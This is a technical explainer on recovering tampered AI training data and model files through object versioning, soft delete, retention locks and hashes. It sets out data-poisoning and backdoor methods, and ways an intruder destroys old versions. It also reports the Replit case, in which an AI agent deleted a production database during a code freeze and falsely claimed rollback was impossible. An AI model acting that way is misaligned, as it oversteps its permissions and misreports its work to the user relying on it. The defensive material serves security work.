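# Audit logs and object versioning for recovering tampered AI training data and models

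## How training data and model files are tampered with, and what recovery requires

Trained AI models and their training data are files, usually kept in an object store. This is a storage service, such as Amazon S3, that keeps whole files ("objects") under names in containers called buckets. Any person or program with the right permission can overwrite or delete these files. Object versioning and audit logs help an organisation recover from tampering. Versioning and related settings keep earlier copies, so a write to an existing name adds a new version and leaves the old one in place. Audit logs record who changed what and when. Investigators can use them with hashes and signatures (short codes computed from a file) to check whether a file has changed since it was stored.

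Little of this is specific to AI, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) makes the same point about the official advice on the subject. The one difficulty AI adds is that symptoms appear far from the fault that caused them. A damaged payroll file produces wrong salaries at the end of the month, whereas weeks of computation turn a damaged training file into a slight shift in billions of numbers, which nobody can read like a spreadsheet.

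### From collected data to the deployed copy

A hypothetical lab keeps 10 terabytes of training text in 10,000 one-gigabyte files, called shards. On day 20, the content of one shard changes. The lab trains a 70-billion-parameter model on the full set from day 30 to day 61, and on day 75 somebody notices a problem. The detection delay, the time between a harmful change and its discovery, is therefore 55 days, and by then the finished model is two weeks old. Even one shard in 10,000 can do harm, because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to teach a model an unwanted behavior.

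The shard is one artifact among several, an artifact being any stored file that a model consists of or that its developers build it from. Different people and programs can write to each. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Artifact | In the example | Who or what can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Web pages and other text, before processing | Whoever runs the source websites; the lab's crawler |
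| Shards | 10,000 files of 1 GB | Data engineers; the processing scripts |
| Tokenizer (the file that sets how text becomes numbers) and configuration | A few small files | Research engineers; automated build jobs |
| Checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) | A series of files from days 30 to 61 | The training job; cluster administrators |
| Final weights | About 140 GB, at two bytes per parameter | The training job; release engineers |
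| Deployed copy | The same 140 GB on every serving machine | The deployment system; the hosting provider |

Many of the writers in the right-hand column are programs, and each acts under an account or key that an intruder can steal. The store cannot distinguish an intruder who holds the training job's key from the training job itself. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, therefore advises organisations to list these non-human identities before an incident: execution roles, API keys, service accounts, the chains of trust between services, and the tokens that let one service act for another. He also advises them to map their training pipelines from end to end. A lab that has done neither will have to work out on day 75 which of its programs had permission to access the shard on day 20.

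Small files deserve as much suspicion as large ones. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an attacker inside the infrastructure may not need to touch the data, because changing how the system interprets it can have the same effect. A tokenizer is a natural place to make such a change.

### Four kinds of harm

An old copy undoes some damage completely and is useless against other damage, so the cases need separating.

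The running example is a case of alteration, in which something replaced the content of a good file in the store. The same can happen to a model file. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance issued in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its partners abroad, divides malicious changes to a model into those that degrade it generally, those that bias or degrade it on particular categories, and backdoors, which let the model behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. An attacker can also put ordinary malicious code into the package in which developers save a model, so that the code runs when somebody loads the file. In all of these cases, restoring a copy saved before the change repairs the file, but it doesn't repair a model that the lab trained on the altered data in the meantime.

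Deletion is easier to detect. When files are deleted, or an intruder encrypts them and demands a ransom, the next job that tries to read them fails, so the damage is noticed within hours or days. Restoring an earlier copy repairs the damage completely, but only if the intruder could not delete or encrypt that copy too. Intruders seeking a ransom have a strong incentive to target earlier copies as well as the current files.

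Training data can also be tampered with before it reaches the lab. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, and it is cheapest to do outside the lab. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two methods. Some well-known image datasets are lists of web addresses, some of them on lapsed domains. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys those domains and puts new content at the old addresses. The guidance estimates that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. Frontrunning poisoning exploits the timing of data snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker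 can edit pages just before then and leave volunteers no time to revert the edits. The guidance cites an analysis estimating that such an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

If the lab downloads such a snapshot, even the first version it stores contains the poisoned documents, so restoring an earlier version can't remove them. The lab has to find the documents, remove them and train again. Versioning helps only by preserving the evidence while the lab searches.

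The remaining kind is accidental. A clean-up script runs with the wrong path, an employee overwrites the production set with a test set, or an AI agent tidies a bucket without being asked. The result is an altered or missing file, which an old copy repairs as well as it repairs sabotage. The difference is that the writer had permission, so access controls allow the write, and a script that signs its output will put valid signatures on the ruined shards. Nobody is trying to hide the change, though, so the log entries are probably accurate.

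Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises guidance on AI agents that CISA, the NSA and agencies from four allied countries issued on 1 May 2026. The risks it lists include agents with more access than their task needs and agents that act in unexpected ways. US agencies have since distinguished between agents that depart from their task without anyone's instruction and agents that follow a planted instruction, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They call the first case a "control incident" and treat the agent in the second as the instrument of an attack. The distinction makes little difference to restoring the bucket, but it matters a great deal when deciding what to fix before giving the agent access again.

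### What a hash proves

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 reads a file of any size and produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing a single character in a one-gigabyte shard flips roughly half of those bits. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but finding a second file that matches a given hash would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts, too many for any computer. A matching hash therefore shows, for practical purposes, that a file has the same content as the file that was originally hashed.

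Hashing the dataset takes little storage or time. The hashes for all 10,000 shards take up 320 kilobytes, and a machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte per second can process the 10 terabytes in under three hours. If the lab had compared the hashes with an older list on day 29, the day before training began, it would have found one mismatch and identified the shard by name.

Checking files against an older list of hashes works only if nobody has altered the list. If the list is in the same bucket as the files, under the same permissions, an intruder can replace a shard and then its entry in the list. Labs therefore sign the list, using a secret key to compute a code that anyone can check but only someone with the key can produce. An intruder who steals the key can also sign an altered list. Hashes also don't show who changed a file or why, and nobody can rebuild lost content from them.

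NCSC-NZ states that a hash or signature verifies data against its source and does not protect against changes someone made before publication. A hash can catch split-view poisoning if the compiler of the image list recorded it while the page was still good, because a later download from the hijacked domain will fail the check. The NSA and its partners advise downloaders to discard whatever fails. In frontrunning, the publisher takes the hash after the malicious edit, so the altered data passes the check. For pages that a lab crawls from the open web, there is usually no curated original to hash.

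### What the 2025 joint guidance recommends

The 2025 document lists ten practices, three of which concern tampering. An organisation should keep a cryptographically signed provenance database (a record of where data came from and what happened to it). The database should include an append-only ledger of data changes, which users can add to but cannot edit or delete from. This is meant to prevent any single party from manipulating the data undetected. The organisation should also use hashes to check data in storage and in transit. Finally, it should sign the original version of a dataset, and whoever makes a later revision should sign that revision, preferably using a scheme that a quantum computer could not break.

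The NSA and its partners recommend that when a lab permanently changes a data element, even by cropping or flipping an image, it store the result as a new entry and document the change. This amounts to versioning, though the text does not use the word. They also recommend that the lab check the database's certificate at the start of a training run. If the check fails, the lab should abort the run and audit the whole database for modifications. In the example, the certificate check is the step that would have mattered, provided it covered the content of each shard.

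The guidance also asks organisations to verify "as much as possible", before they take data in, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* objects that such screening is practical for smaller, single-purpose systems but not really feasible at the scale of data that large language models need. The objection is hard to dispute, since 10 terabytes of plain English, at about six bytes per word, is some 1.7 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 12,000 years to read it. Screening at this scale therefore has to be automated, and the guidance concedes that subtle edits can look valid to a human reviewer and still affect what a machine learns. It calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". It also advises organisations that cannot do the necessary checking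 to avoid web-crawled data until some trust infrastructure exists, which, taken literally, would stop much language-model training.

But the objection applies to judging content, not to hashing and signing stored files. Hashing doesn't require understanding the content, and three hours of machine time is enough for the whole set. As datasets grow, screening incoming data becomes impractical long before protecting the data a lab already holds does.

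### The three questions of recovery

Prevention stops a harmful change, for instance by refusing a write. Detection reveals that one has happened, and recovery returns the organisation to a good state. A lab needs hash checks to detect changes and stored old versions to recover from them, because neither can do both. Detecting tampering from the model's behaviour alone is unreliable. The NSA and its partners suggest that abrupt changes in performance point to an attacker and slow ones to natural drift in the input data, but a backdoored model performs normally until its trigger appears in the input, so there is no change in performance to detect before then.

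None of the ten practices of 2025 is about restoring data. Official texts from 2026 go further. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes the March guidance as a revised and expanded edition made with agencies from seven other countries. The guidance recommends isolating external data until it has passed tests, and keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified and approved. On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluating AI agents. According to The National Law Review, these include preserving weights, intermediate checkpoints and tamper-resistant logs as evidence, and rebuilding from "verified baselines" of weights, software and tool settings. The list of baselines does not include training data. NIST plans guidance on incidents that involve training data but has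 set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

To have a verified baseline, a lab needs to be able to answer three questions. The first is whether a clean copy still exists. In the example, a copy of the shard from before day 20 has to survive for 55 days after the shard is replaced, somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

Tampering may have entered a file before its latest version, and more than one version may contain it. Suppose an engineer corrects typing errors in a shard on day 10, someone tampers with the shard on day 20, and the engineer makes more corrections on day 25. The day 25 version has a valid signature from an honest engineer, but it still contains the tampering because the engineer started from the altered file. The day 10 version is therefore the rollback point, the latest version that investigators accept as clean. After restoring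 it, the lab must redo the day 25 corrections.

Restoring one gigabyte of data takes seconds, but it doesn't change the 70-billion-parameter model that the lab built from the bad copy. The damage may also have spread to versions that the lab adapted for particular customers, or to other models built on this one. If the lab kept no record of which shards went into which training run, it has to treat every model that it trained after day 20 as suspect.

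## Object versioning and soft delete

Whether a clean copy of the shard still exists on day 75 depends on settings that somebody chose, or never looked at, before day 20. A lab that accepted the defaults for a new bucket in Amazon S3 has already lost it. S3 then keeps one copy of each object, and a write to an existing name replaces that copy. As AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains, the bucket's owner or another authorised user has to turn versioning on. (AWS, or Amazon Web Services, is the part of Amazon that runs S3.)

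### Overwriting and deleting in a versioned bucket

Once versioning is on, S3 gives every object it stores a version ID. Only S3 can generate these IDs, and nobody can edit them. Real IDs are long, random-looking strings, so let "v1" stand for the ID of the clean shard.

On day 20, somebody uploads different content under the shard's name. S3 stores the upload as a complete second object, v2, and makes it the current version. The clean v1 stays in the bucket as a noncurrent version, AWS's term for a version that a newer one has replaced. A training job that requests the shard by name alone receives v2 without any error or warning. The job can still get the clean 1 GB shard by also specifying the version ID v1.

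A simple delete request, which names an object but no version, removes no data. Instead, S3 adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder with its own version ID, and treats it as the current version. Anyone who then requests the object by name gets a 404 "not found" error, the same error as for an object that never existed. Ordinary bucket listings also omit the object, according to AWS's *Working with delete markers*. To see the marker and the versions beneath it, an investigator has to send a separate ListObjectVersions request or choose "Show versions" in the web console. Requesting the marker by its version ID returns a different error, along with the time S3 created the marker, which is the time of the deletion.

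In S3, a delete request that includes a version ID permanently destroys that version and adds no delete marker. If somebody deletes v2, v1 becomes current again and jobs go back to reading the clean data. An intruder who replaces the shard and then deletes v1 by its ID removes the lab's clean copy without causing any failed reads, because jobs keep reading v2.

S3 creates a new version of an object only when someone writes the object again, not when someone changes its tags (short labels attached to it). If a lab tags shards "approved" or "rejected" and selects training data by tag, it can't use versioning to find out what a shard's tag was last month.

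### Putting the old version back

An administrator can restore a deleted shard by deleting its delete marker, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains. AWS's *Restoring previous versions* describes two ways to recover version v1 of a shard after v2 has overwritten it. The administrator can copy v1 to the same key, which creates a v3 with v1's content and keeps all three versions, or permanently delete v2, which makes v1 the current version again.

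The next training run reads clean text whether the lab restores v1 by copying it as a new version or by deleting v2. But deleting v2 destroys evidence. Investigators can compare v2 with v1 to see what the intruder changed, and so learn what to look for in the finished model. The S3 web console can restore an object in place only by deletion, and AWS's sample Python program also rolls an object back by deleting every later version. Copying requires a command-line tool or a program. Deletion is fine when someone has saved the wrong draft of a report, but in a tampering case the lab should copy.

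Restoring thousands of objects by hand isn't practical. AWS's *Undoing Changes in S3 Files* describes an open-source tool that returns a bucket to its state at a chosen second. The tool adds or removes delete markers and copies old versions to make them current again, so it never destroys anything, and an administrator can review its list of operations before it runs. AWS claims that it reverts ten million changes in under an hour. Another AWS page gives the figure as one million, for a bucket of ten billion objects, but either speed is ample for 10,000 shards. Getting the inventory that the tool needs may take longer, because S3's standard inventory service can take up to 48 hours to deliver one. The lab can avoid that wait if it has already switched on a faster metadata feature.

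A tool like this is better suited to mass deletion, where every change after a certain moment is damage, than to the altered shard. If the lab's engineers legitimately rewrite 5% of shards each month, they will have rewritten about 900 between day 20 and day 75. Returning the whole bucket to day 19 to repair one file would undo all that work.

### Soft delete at Google and Microsoft

Soft delete keeps deleted data for a fixed period and then destroys it. Google Cloud turns it on for every new bucket with a period of seven days, and it covers overwritten objects as well as deleted ones. Customers can set any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off. Users can only list or restore a soft-deleted object, and nobody can read, modify or permanently delete it. If a live object already has the same name, the restored copy replaces it and the replaced object becomes soft-deleted. When a restored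 copy replaces an altered training shard, the altered shard is therefore kept for at least the retention period.

Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage uses the terms "blob" for an object and "container" for a bucket. Customers can keep deleted blobs for 1 to 365 days. Soft delete for blobs is on by default in storage accounts created through Microsoft's web portal, and the deployment template in Microsoft's documentation sets the retention period to seven days. Containers have a separate soft-delete setting, which Microsoft (2021) also set to seven days by default for accounts created through the portal.

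| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for new storage | Versioning off | Soft delete on | Soft delete on, for accounts created in the portal |
| How long old data lasts by default | With versioning on, until a person or an expiry rule deletes it | 7 days | 7 days |
| Periods a customer can choose | One day or more | 7 to 90 days, or off | 1 to 365 days, or off |

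Google and Microsoft also offer optional versioning, and Google's soft delete covers noncurrent versions. With both features on, deleting or overwriting the live shard makes it a noncurrent version, and deleting that version makes it soft-deleted. If an intruder replaces the shard and then deletes the clean noncurrent version, the clean version can still be recovered for at least another week. In S3, deleting that version by its ID would remove it permanently.

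### The retention window against the detection delay

To control storage costs, AWS recommends adding an expiry rule to versioned S3 buckets, which permanently deletes old versions after a set number of days. AWS calls this period the recovery window and says it is commonly 7 to 90 days. The count starts when a newer version replaces the old one, so the clean shard's age on day 20 doesn't affect how long it remains recoverable.

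With a 7-day window, S3 deletes the clean shard on day 27, before training begins. A 30-day window ends on day 50, when training is two-thirds complete. Only the 90-day window, which ends on day 110, still preserves the clean shard when somebody notices the problem on day 75.

The seven-day defaults make sense for deletion, which breaks something within hours. But a lab that checks for alteration only in the finished model can't detect it until day 61, 41 days after the change, so it needs a retention window at least that long. The window also has to cover the investigation. On day 75, 35 days remain before the clean shard expires, and investigators who don't yet know which shard to look for can easily take that long. AWS advises suspending expiry rules as soon as an incident begins, which costs little and keeps the clean shard from expiring.

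A lab can't know how long a subtle change will go unnoticed, and a backdoor may never be noticed if nobody types its trigger. The lab therefore needs to detect changes sooner as well as lengthen the retention window. The hash check of all 10,000 shards takes under three hours, and a lab that runs it every week learns of any change in the store within seven days, so a 30-day window would be comfortable. The check also takes some human effort. Engineers' own rewrites, at 5% of shards a month, produce more than a hundred mismatches a week, and somebody has to match each one to a change that a colleague meant to make.

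An S3 expiry rule can also keep a set number of old versions of each object regardless of age, up to 100 according to AWS. A rule that keeps one would still have held the clean shard on day 75, even with a 7-day window, provided nobody had written to the shard again. This works well against accidents, but an intruder can defeat it by uploading the altered shard twice. The second upload makes the clean version the second-newest of the old versions, and S3 deletes it when the seven days are up.

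### What the old versions cost

S3 stores each version whole, and AWS charges for it as a separate object. If engineers rewrite 5% of the shards each month, they leave behind 500 old versions, or 0.5 TB. With a 90-day window, the old versions level off at 1.5 TB, which adds 15% to the 10 TB. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the lab pays $30 a month on top of $200. Keeping old versions for a full year would take about 6 TB and cost $120 a month, still very little compared with the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model for a month.

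The storage bill depends on how many shards change, however small each change is. A script that corrects one character in every shard leaves a complete second copy of the dataset, and the lab pays for 20 TB until the retention window ends. Frequent writes are even worse, since a training job that saves its 140 GB of weights every hour under the same name leaves more than 3 TB of old versions a day.

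Costs like these lead providers to recommend short windows. Microsoft warns that versioning creates a new version on every write, and suggests a rule that deletes old versions automatically. Whoever sets that rule, probably with the storage bill in mind, also decides how late the lab can discover tampering and still recover. Google's advice to keep short-lived data in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off is more useful to the example lab, because heavy traffic in temporary files then doesn't force a short window on everything else. The shards, which change slowly and matter for a long time, can then have a window of 90 days or more.

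### How an intruder gets rid of old versions

Versioning protects the shards from people and programs that can write to the bucket, but anyone who can administer the bucket can undo that protection. AWS names three permissions that an organisation should deny to every role that doesn't need them, and a training job needs none of them.

An intruder with permission to delete versions by ID can work through the list that ListObjectVersions returns and destroy every old copy. A stolen access key alone is not enough to do this if the bucket uses S3's MFA delete, which requires the bucket owner to present a second form of authentication, such as a code from a separate device, in any request to delete a version or change the versioning setting.

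An attacker with permission to change the versioning setting could also suspend versioning. Existing versions, including the clean v1, would survive. But AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets* explains that every object written after the suspension gets the version ID "null", and that a later write under the same name overwrites the null version. Even a simple delete would then destroy data, because S3 replaces the null version with a delete marker, as AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* describes.

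Objects that were in the bucket before versioning was turned on keep the ID "null". Suppose the lab uploaded its 10,000 shards first and turned versioning on a month later. The shards would appear to be protected, since an ordinary overwrite keeps the old copy. But an intruder who suspends versioning and then overwrites the shards destroys the originals, because the new copies also get the ID "null" and replace them. Uploading the shards again with versioning on prevents this by giving them unique IDs.

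The remaining permission, to change expiry rules, is perhaps the most convenient for an intruder, because a single configuration request can make S3 delete many old versions. According to AWS's *Expiring objects*, a new rule applies to objects already in the bucket as well as to later ones. Cutting the window from 90 days to one therefore makes every version replaced more than a day ago due for deletion. Google's soft delete protects better against this. A deleted or overwritten object keeps the retention period that was in force at the time, even if the policy later changes, and expiry rules don't affect soft-deleted objects. Shortening the policy on day 21 wouldn't have affected the clean shard. However, an intruder who planned ahead would turn soft delete off on day 19, wait the 30 seconds that Google says the change may need, and then replace the shard.

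An intruder with enough permissions can delete everything at once. Google warns that soft delete can't restore anything from a deleted project, the unit that contains a customer's buckets. It recommends placing a lien on the project, which blocks deletion until somebody removes the lien, or keeping backups of critical data in a different project. Microsoft says soft delete for blobs doesn't protect against deletion of the container or the storage account. The safest arrangement is a second copy under a separate account with separate administrators, ideally with a retention lock, which stops even an administrator from deleting a version early.

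### The Codefinger campaign

In January 2025 the security company Halcyon reported an extortion campaign against S3 customers by an attacker it named Codefinger. According to Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), Codefinger got in with AWS access keys that customers had exposed or lost, not through a flaw in S3. It chose keys with permission to read and write objects, then had S3 encrypt the victims' files using SSE-C (server-side encryption with customer-provided keys). Under SSE-C, the customer sends an encryption key with each request, and S3 discards the key after using it. AWS's activity log records only a code computed from the key, and nobody can reconstruct the key from that code. Codefinger generated the encryption keys, so only Codefinger could decrypt the files. It also set expiry rules to delete the files within seven days and left a ransom note in each directory. Halcyon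 knew of two victims.

Halcyon wrote that there was no known way to recover the data without paying. Ten days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) made an exception for victims who had turned on versioning. This fits how S3 works, because an attacker has to write an existing object again to encrypt it with SSE-C, and in a versioned bucket that write creates a new version and keeps the readable original. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, doesn't mention versioning among its countermeasures or say whether either victim had used it.

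Versioning would not have been enough in every case, though. Setting an expiry rule takes more than read and write access, so at least some of the stolen keys must have carried administrative permissions. A rule that expires only current versions does little harm in a versioned bucket, because S3 just adds delete markers. If the rule also covers noncurrent versions, it destroys the readable originals, and the victim has at most seven days to find and remove it. An attacker whose key can delete versions by ID can destroy the originals immediately. Versioning also doesn't help a lab recover a copy of its weights that the attacker downloaded before encrypting them.

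AWS has since changed its defaults so that S3 refuses SSE-C writes in new buckets unless the customer turns the option on. AWS also disabled SSE-C in existing buckets, except in accounts that held any SSE-C objects, where every existing bucket kept the old setting. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 November 2025 and the start of the rollout to 6 April 2026. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* says the rollout was completed in April 2026 and lists the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions as exceptions.

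AWS's *Advanced notice* explains the new default by saying that AWS's own key management service has made SSE-C unnecessary for most customers. It doesn't mention Codefinger. The change removes an easy method of attack but leaves others. An intruder with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn SSE-C back on. An intruder without that permission can download the files, encrypt them on another machine and upload the results as ordinary writes, which takes longer for 10 TB but works just as well. Versioning gives the same protection as before against both methods, because the encrypted file still arrives as a new version.

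### Accidents at Kyoto University and on Replit

Large losses also happen without an attacker. In December 2021, Kyoto University's supercomputing centre lost about 77 TB of research data, around 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups. The university's *Data loss in storage* (2021) states that the deletions ran for just over 43 hours, from the afternoon of 14 December to midday on 16 December, and that backups could not restore the files of four groups.

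A backup script caused the loss, according to a letter of apology from the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), translated by the technology news site The Stack. The script included a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE's staff renamed a variable to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version over the old one while the old one was still running. The system switched to the new version partway through, where the variable had no value, so the delete command ran on the research files instead of the log directory. It deleted only files that nobody had updated since 3 December. For a research group, those are often the finished results, and the same error would delete all of a training set that engineers completed a month ago.

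The centre did have a second copy, but it gave little protection against deletion. According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the centre periodically synchronised its main disks with a second set, and any file that had disappeared from the first set was then deleted from the second. A mirror like this helps when a disk fails, but it would have copied the altered shard over the clean one at the next synchronisation. The university has since changed the system to keep one earlier generation of deleted files for about a week, storage permitting, and it advises users to make their own backups of important files on another system. A week would have been enough for an accident that staff discovered within two days, but the clean shard would have been kept only until day 27.

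An AI agent caused the other loss. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its users. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying that the rollback had worked.

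The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. According to the same passage, rollback also discards the conversation with the agent, so a user who wants to know later why the agent deleted the data should save the conversation before rolling back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim.

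People and programs can easily make the same mistake in S3. After a simple delete, an agent that tries to read the shard gets a 404 error, and an ordinary listing doesn't show the file. The 404 response includes a header showing that a delete marker is hiding the shard, but an agent that looks only at the error code may well report that the data is gone. Somebody should check such a report by running ListObjectVersions on the bucket.

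## Retention locks and the duty to delete

A retention lock protects old versions even from an intruder with an administrator's permissions, because the store blocks any attempt to delete or change a locked version before a set date. Vendors also call this "write once, read many", or WORM. The drawback is that the lab cannot delete the locked data before that date either, even when it has a legal duty to do so.

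### Who can lift a lock

S3's retention lock, Object Lock, works only in versioned buckets. A lab locks a version by setting a retain-until date and choosing one of the two modes defined in AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the version or shorten the lock if their request includes a bypass header. The S3 web console adds that header by default, so deleting a locked version there succeeds if the administrator has the permission. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version, shorten the lock or change the mode, not even the root user, which has full power over the account.

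A legal hold has no end date, and any user with the legal hold permission can place or remove one. AWS states that bypassing governance mode leaves a hold in place. A lab can therefore require two people for every early deletion by giving storage administrators the bypass permission and lawyers the hold permission. AWS's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data* suggests a similar division of duties during an investigation.

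Google and Microsoft offer close equivalents under other names:

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that authorised staff can lift | Governance mode | Unlocked retention | Unlocked policy |
| Lock that nobody can shorten | Compliance mode | Locked retention | Locked policy |
| Protection with no end date | Legal hold | Object hold | Legal hold |
| Effect of a write to a locked file's name | Creates a new version | Fails, or creates a new version if versioning is on | Fails, or creates a new version if versioning is on |

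Azure retention policies start unlocked so that customers can test them, and Microsoft recommends locking them soon, typically within 24 hours. Azure keeps an audit log of changes to container-wide policies and holds, but not of changes to those on single versions. An investigator may therefore find no record in that log of who shortened an unlocked policy on one shard.

Extending a lock is much easier than shortening one. On S3, anyone with permission to set a retention period can also lengthen it, so an intruder could lock terabytes of junk in compliance mode for decades and leave the lab with the storage bill. A bucket policy can set a maximum retention period. It can also set a minimum, which the lab needs because a retention period set by the uploader overrides the bucket's default.

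### The clean version beneath the current one

An S3 lock protects a specific version of an object, so new versions can still be uploaded under the same name. If the lab had locked all 10,000 shards in compliance mode before day 20, the intruder's upload would still have succeeded, creating v2 and leaving the clean text intact in the locked v1. On day 30 the training job would have fetched the shard by name and received v2. Delete requests that don't specify a version ID also still succeed. Only a request to delete v1 by its version ID gets an "access denied" error.

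The lock therefore lets the lab recover the original text but doesn't keep the altered text out of the model. To keep it out, the training job has to request each shard by a fixed version ID or check its hash.

If the bucket has a default lock of 90 days, the lock also applies to the altered shard, v2. Unless the intruder chose a shorter lock when he uploaded v2, S3 keeps it until day 110 and he can't remove the evidence before then. The lab can't delete v2 either, so it has to restore the shard by copying v1, which is also the better method.

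On Google and Azure, a lab can make the lock cover the name by leaving versioning off. Google Cloud then refuses to replace a file that is still under retention, so the write on day 20 would have failed. Engineers also have to save each correction to a shard under a new name. That is a nuisance for shards they rewrite every month, but it suits final weights, which nobody has a good reason to overwrite.

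A default lock also starts earlier than an S3 expiry rule, because it counts from the day the version was created rather than the day a newer version replaced it. If the lab wrote the shard 60 days before the example begins and locked it for 90, the lock runs out on day 30. Anyone with permission to delete versions can destroy v1 from then on, and the lab doesn't notice a problem for another 45 days. Google's documentation describes a case in which a bucket receives a one-year policy and an object already two years old gets no protection.

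S3's variable retention avoids this. The lab turns on an "event hold" with a duration of, say, 90 days, and while the hold is on, the retain-until date stays 90 days in the future. Releasing the hold stops the date from moving. An intruder who releases it on day 20 still can't delete v1 until day 110, and shortening the duration first wouldn't help, because S3 never moves the date earlier. In governance mode, however, someone with the bypass permission can delete v1 before that date.

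### Losing data that is still locked

Many organisations encrypt stored files with keys that they manage themselves through the provider's key service. Anyone who destroys such a key makes the files unreadable, even if a retention lock protects the files from deletion. Google Cloud prevents this by blocking the destruction of a key version that encrypts a locked object until the object's retention period has passed and nobody has a hold on it.

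AWS delays the deletion of a key by 7 to 30 days, as set by whoever schedules it, and the customer can cancel at any time before the period ends. The key can't be used for cryptographic operations during that period, so a lab that reads its shards every week would probably notice. A backup copy that nobody reads is at greater risk. To protect it, the lab should set the alarm that AWS offers for attempts to use a key awaiting deletion, and regularly run a test that tries to use the key. Alternatively, the lab can encrypt the backup with a key that AWS owns or manages, since customers can't delete those.

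The only way AWS offers to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to close the account. AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days and then deletes them. During those 90 days, the customer can reopen the account by contacting support and paying any outstanding balance. Only the root user can close a standalone account, but a group administrator can close an account in a centrally managed group from the central console. AWS limits these closures to 10% of the group's accounts in 30 days but always allows at least ten, so the limit wouldn't protect a small lab.

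Google automatically places a lien on a project that contains a locked bucket, which blocks deletion of the project, but the project's owner can remove the lien. Azure blocks deletion of a storage account while a locked policy covers data in it. However, Microsoft's ordinary contract terms apply if the customer stops paying, so a missed payment, for example because a company credit card has expired, also puts locked data at risk.

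A lock can also come too late. If the lab locks its shards on day 40, after one has been altered, it may protect the altered version and leave the earlier, clean version open to deletion.

A second copy in a separate account guards against most of these dangers, provided it has its own encryption keys. S3 can replicate objects automatically to another region and another account, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock*. If one central administrator can close both accounts, or one key encrypts both copies, the lab can still lose both at once. Deleting keys, closing accounts and removing liens should each need approval from at least two people, so that an intruder would have to steal two people's credentials.

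These measures are of little use unless the lab tests its restores. A useful test reads locked versions from the second account, decrypts them and compares their hashes with the lab's signed list. For the example dataset, a full test takes about as long as the weekly hash check, and testing a random sample of 100 shards takes less than two minutes.

### Locking petabytes of existing data

The example lab could lock its 10,000 shards in an afternoon, but an organisation with petabytes of older data has to plan more. A petabyte of one-gigabyte shards is a million objects, and a collection that stores each image as a separate file can contain billions.

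On S3, the administrator first enables Object Lock on the bucket, which also turns on versioning but doesn't lock any objects. A default retention period locks only objects uploaded after it is set. To lock existing objects, the administrator needs S3 Batch Operations, a service that applies one action to every object on a list. Each entry on the list includes the bucket and object names and, optionally, a version ID. Without a version ID, the job locks the object's latest version.

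The quickest way to produce the list is to have S3 generate it on demand, but that list includes only the latest versions. Using it for the altered shard would lock v2 and leave v1 unprotected. To lock older versions, the administrator needs an inventory report that lists their IDs, and can query that report to find objects that have no lock.

The job also needs a role with permission to set locks, and the lab should revoke that permission afterwards. Data that needs different retention periods goes into separate lists and separate jobs. When a job ends, S3 writes a report with the result for each object. Somebody has to read it, because any object the job failed to lock is still unprotected.

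AWS strongly recommends testing first with governance mode or a short compliance period, such as one day. A lab that mistypes a compliance date as 2126 instead of 2027 will have to either pay to store the data for a century or close the account.

Google's bucket-wide policy is simpler because it applies to existing objects immediately. Azure takes longer because, according to Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, an existing container must be migrated before it supports locks on individual versions. A storage account can migrate ten containers at a time, and nobody can remove the feature from a container afterwards.

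### The right to erasure

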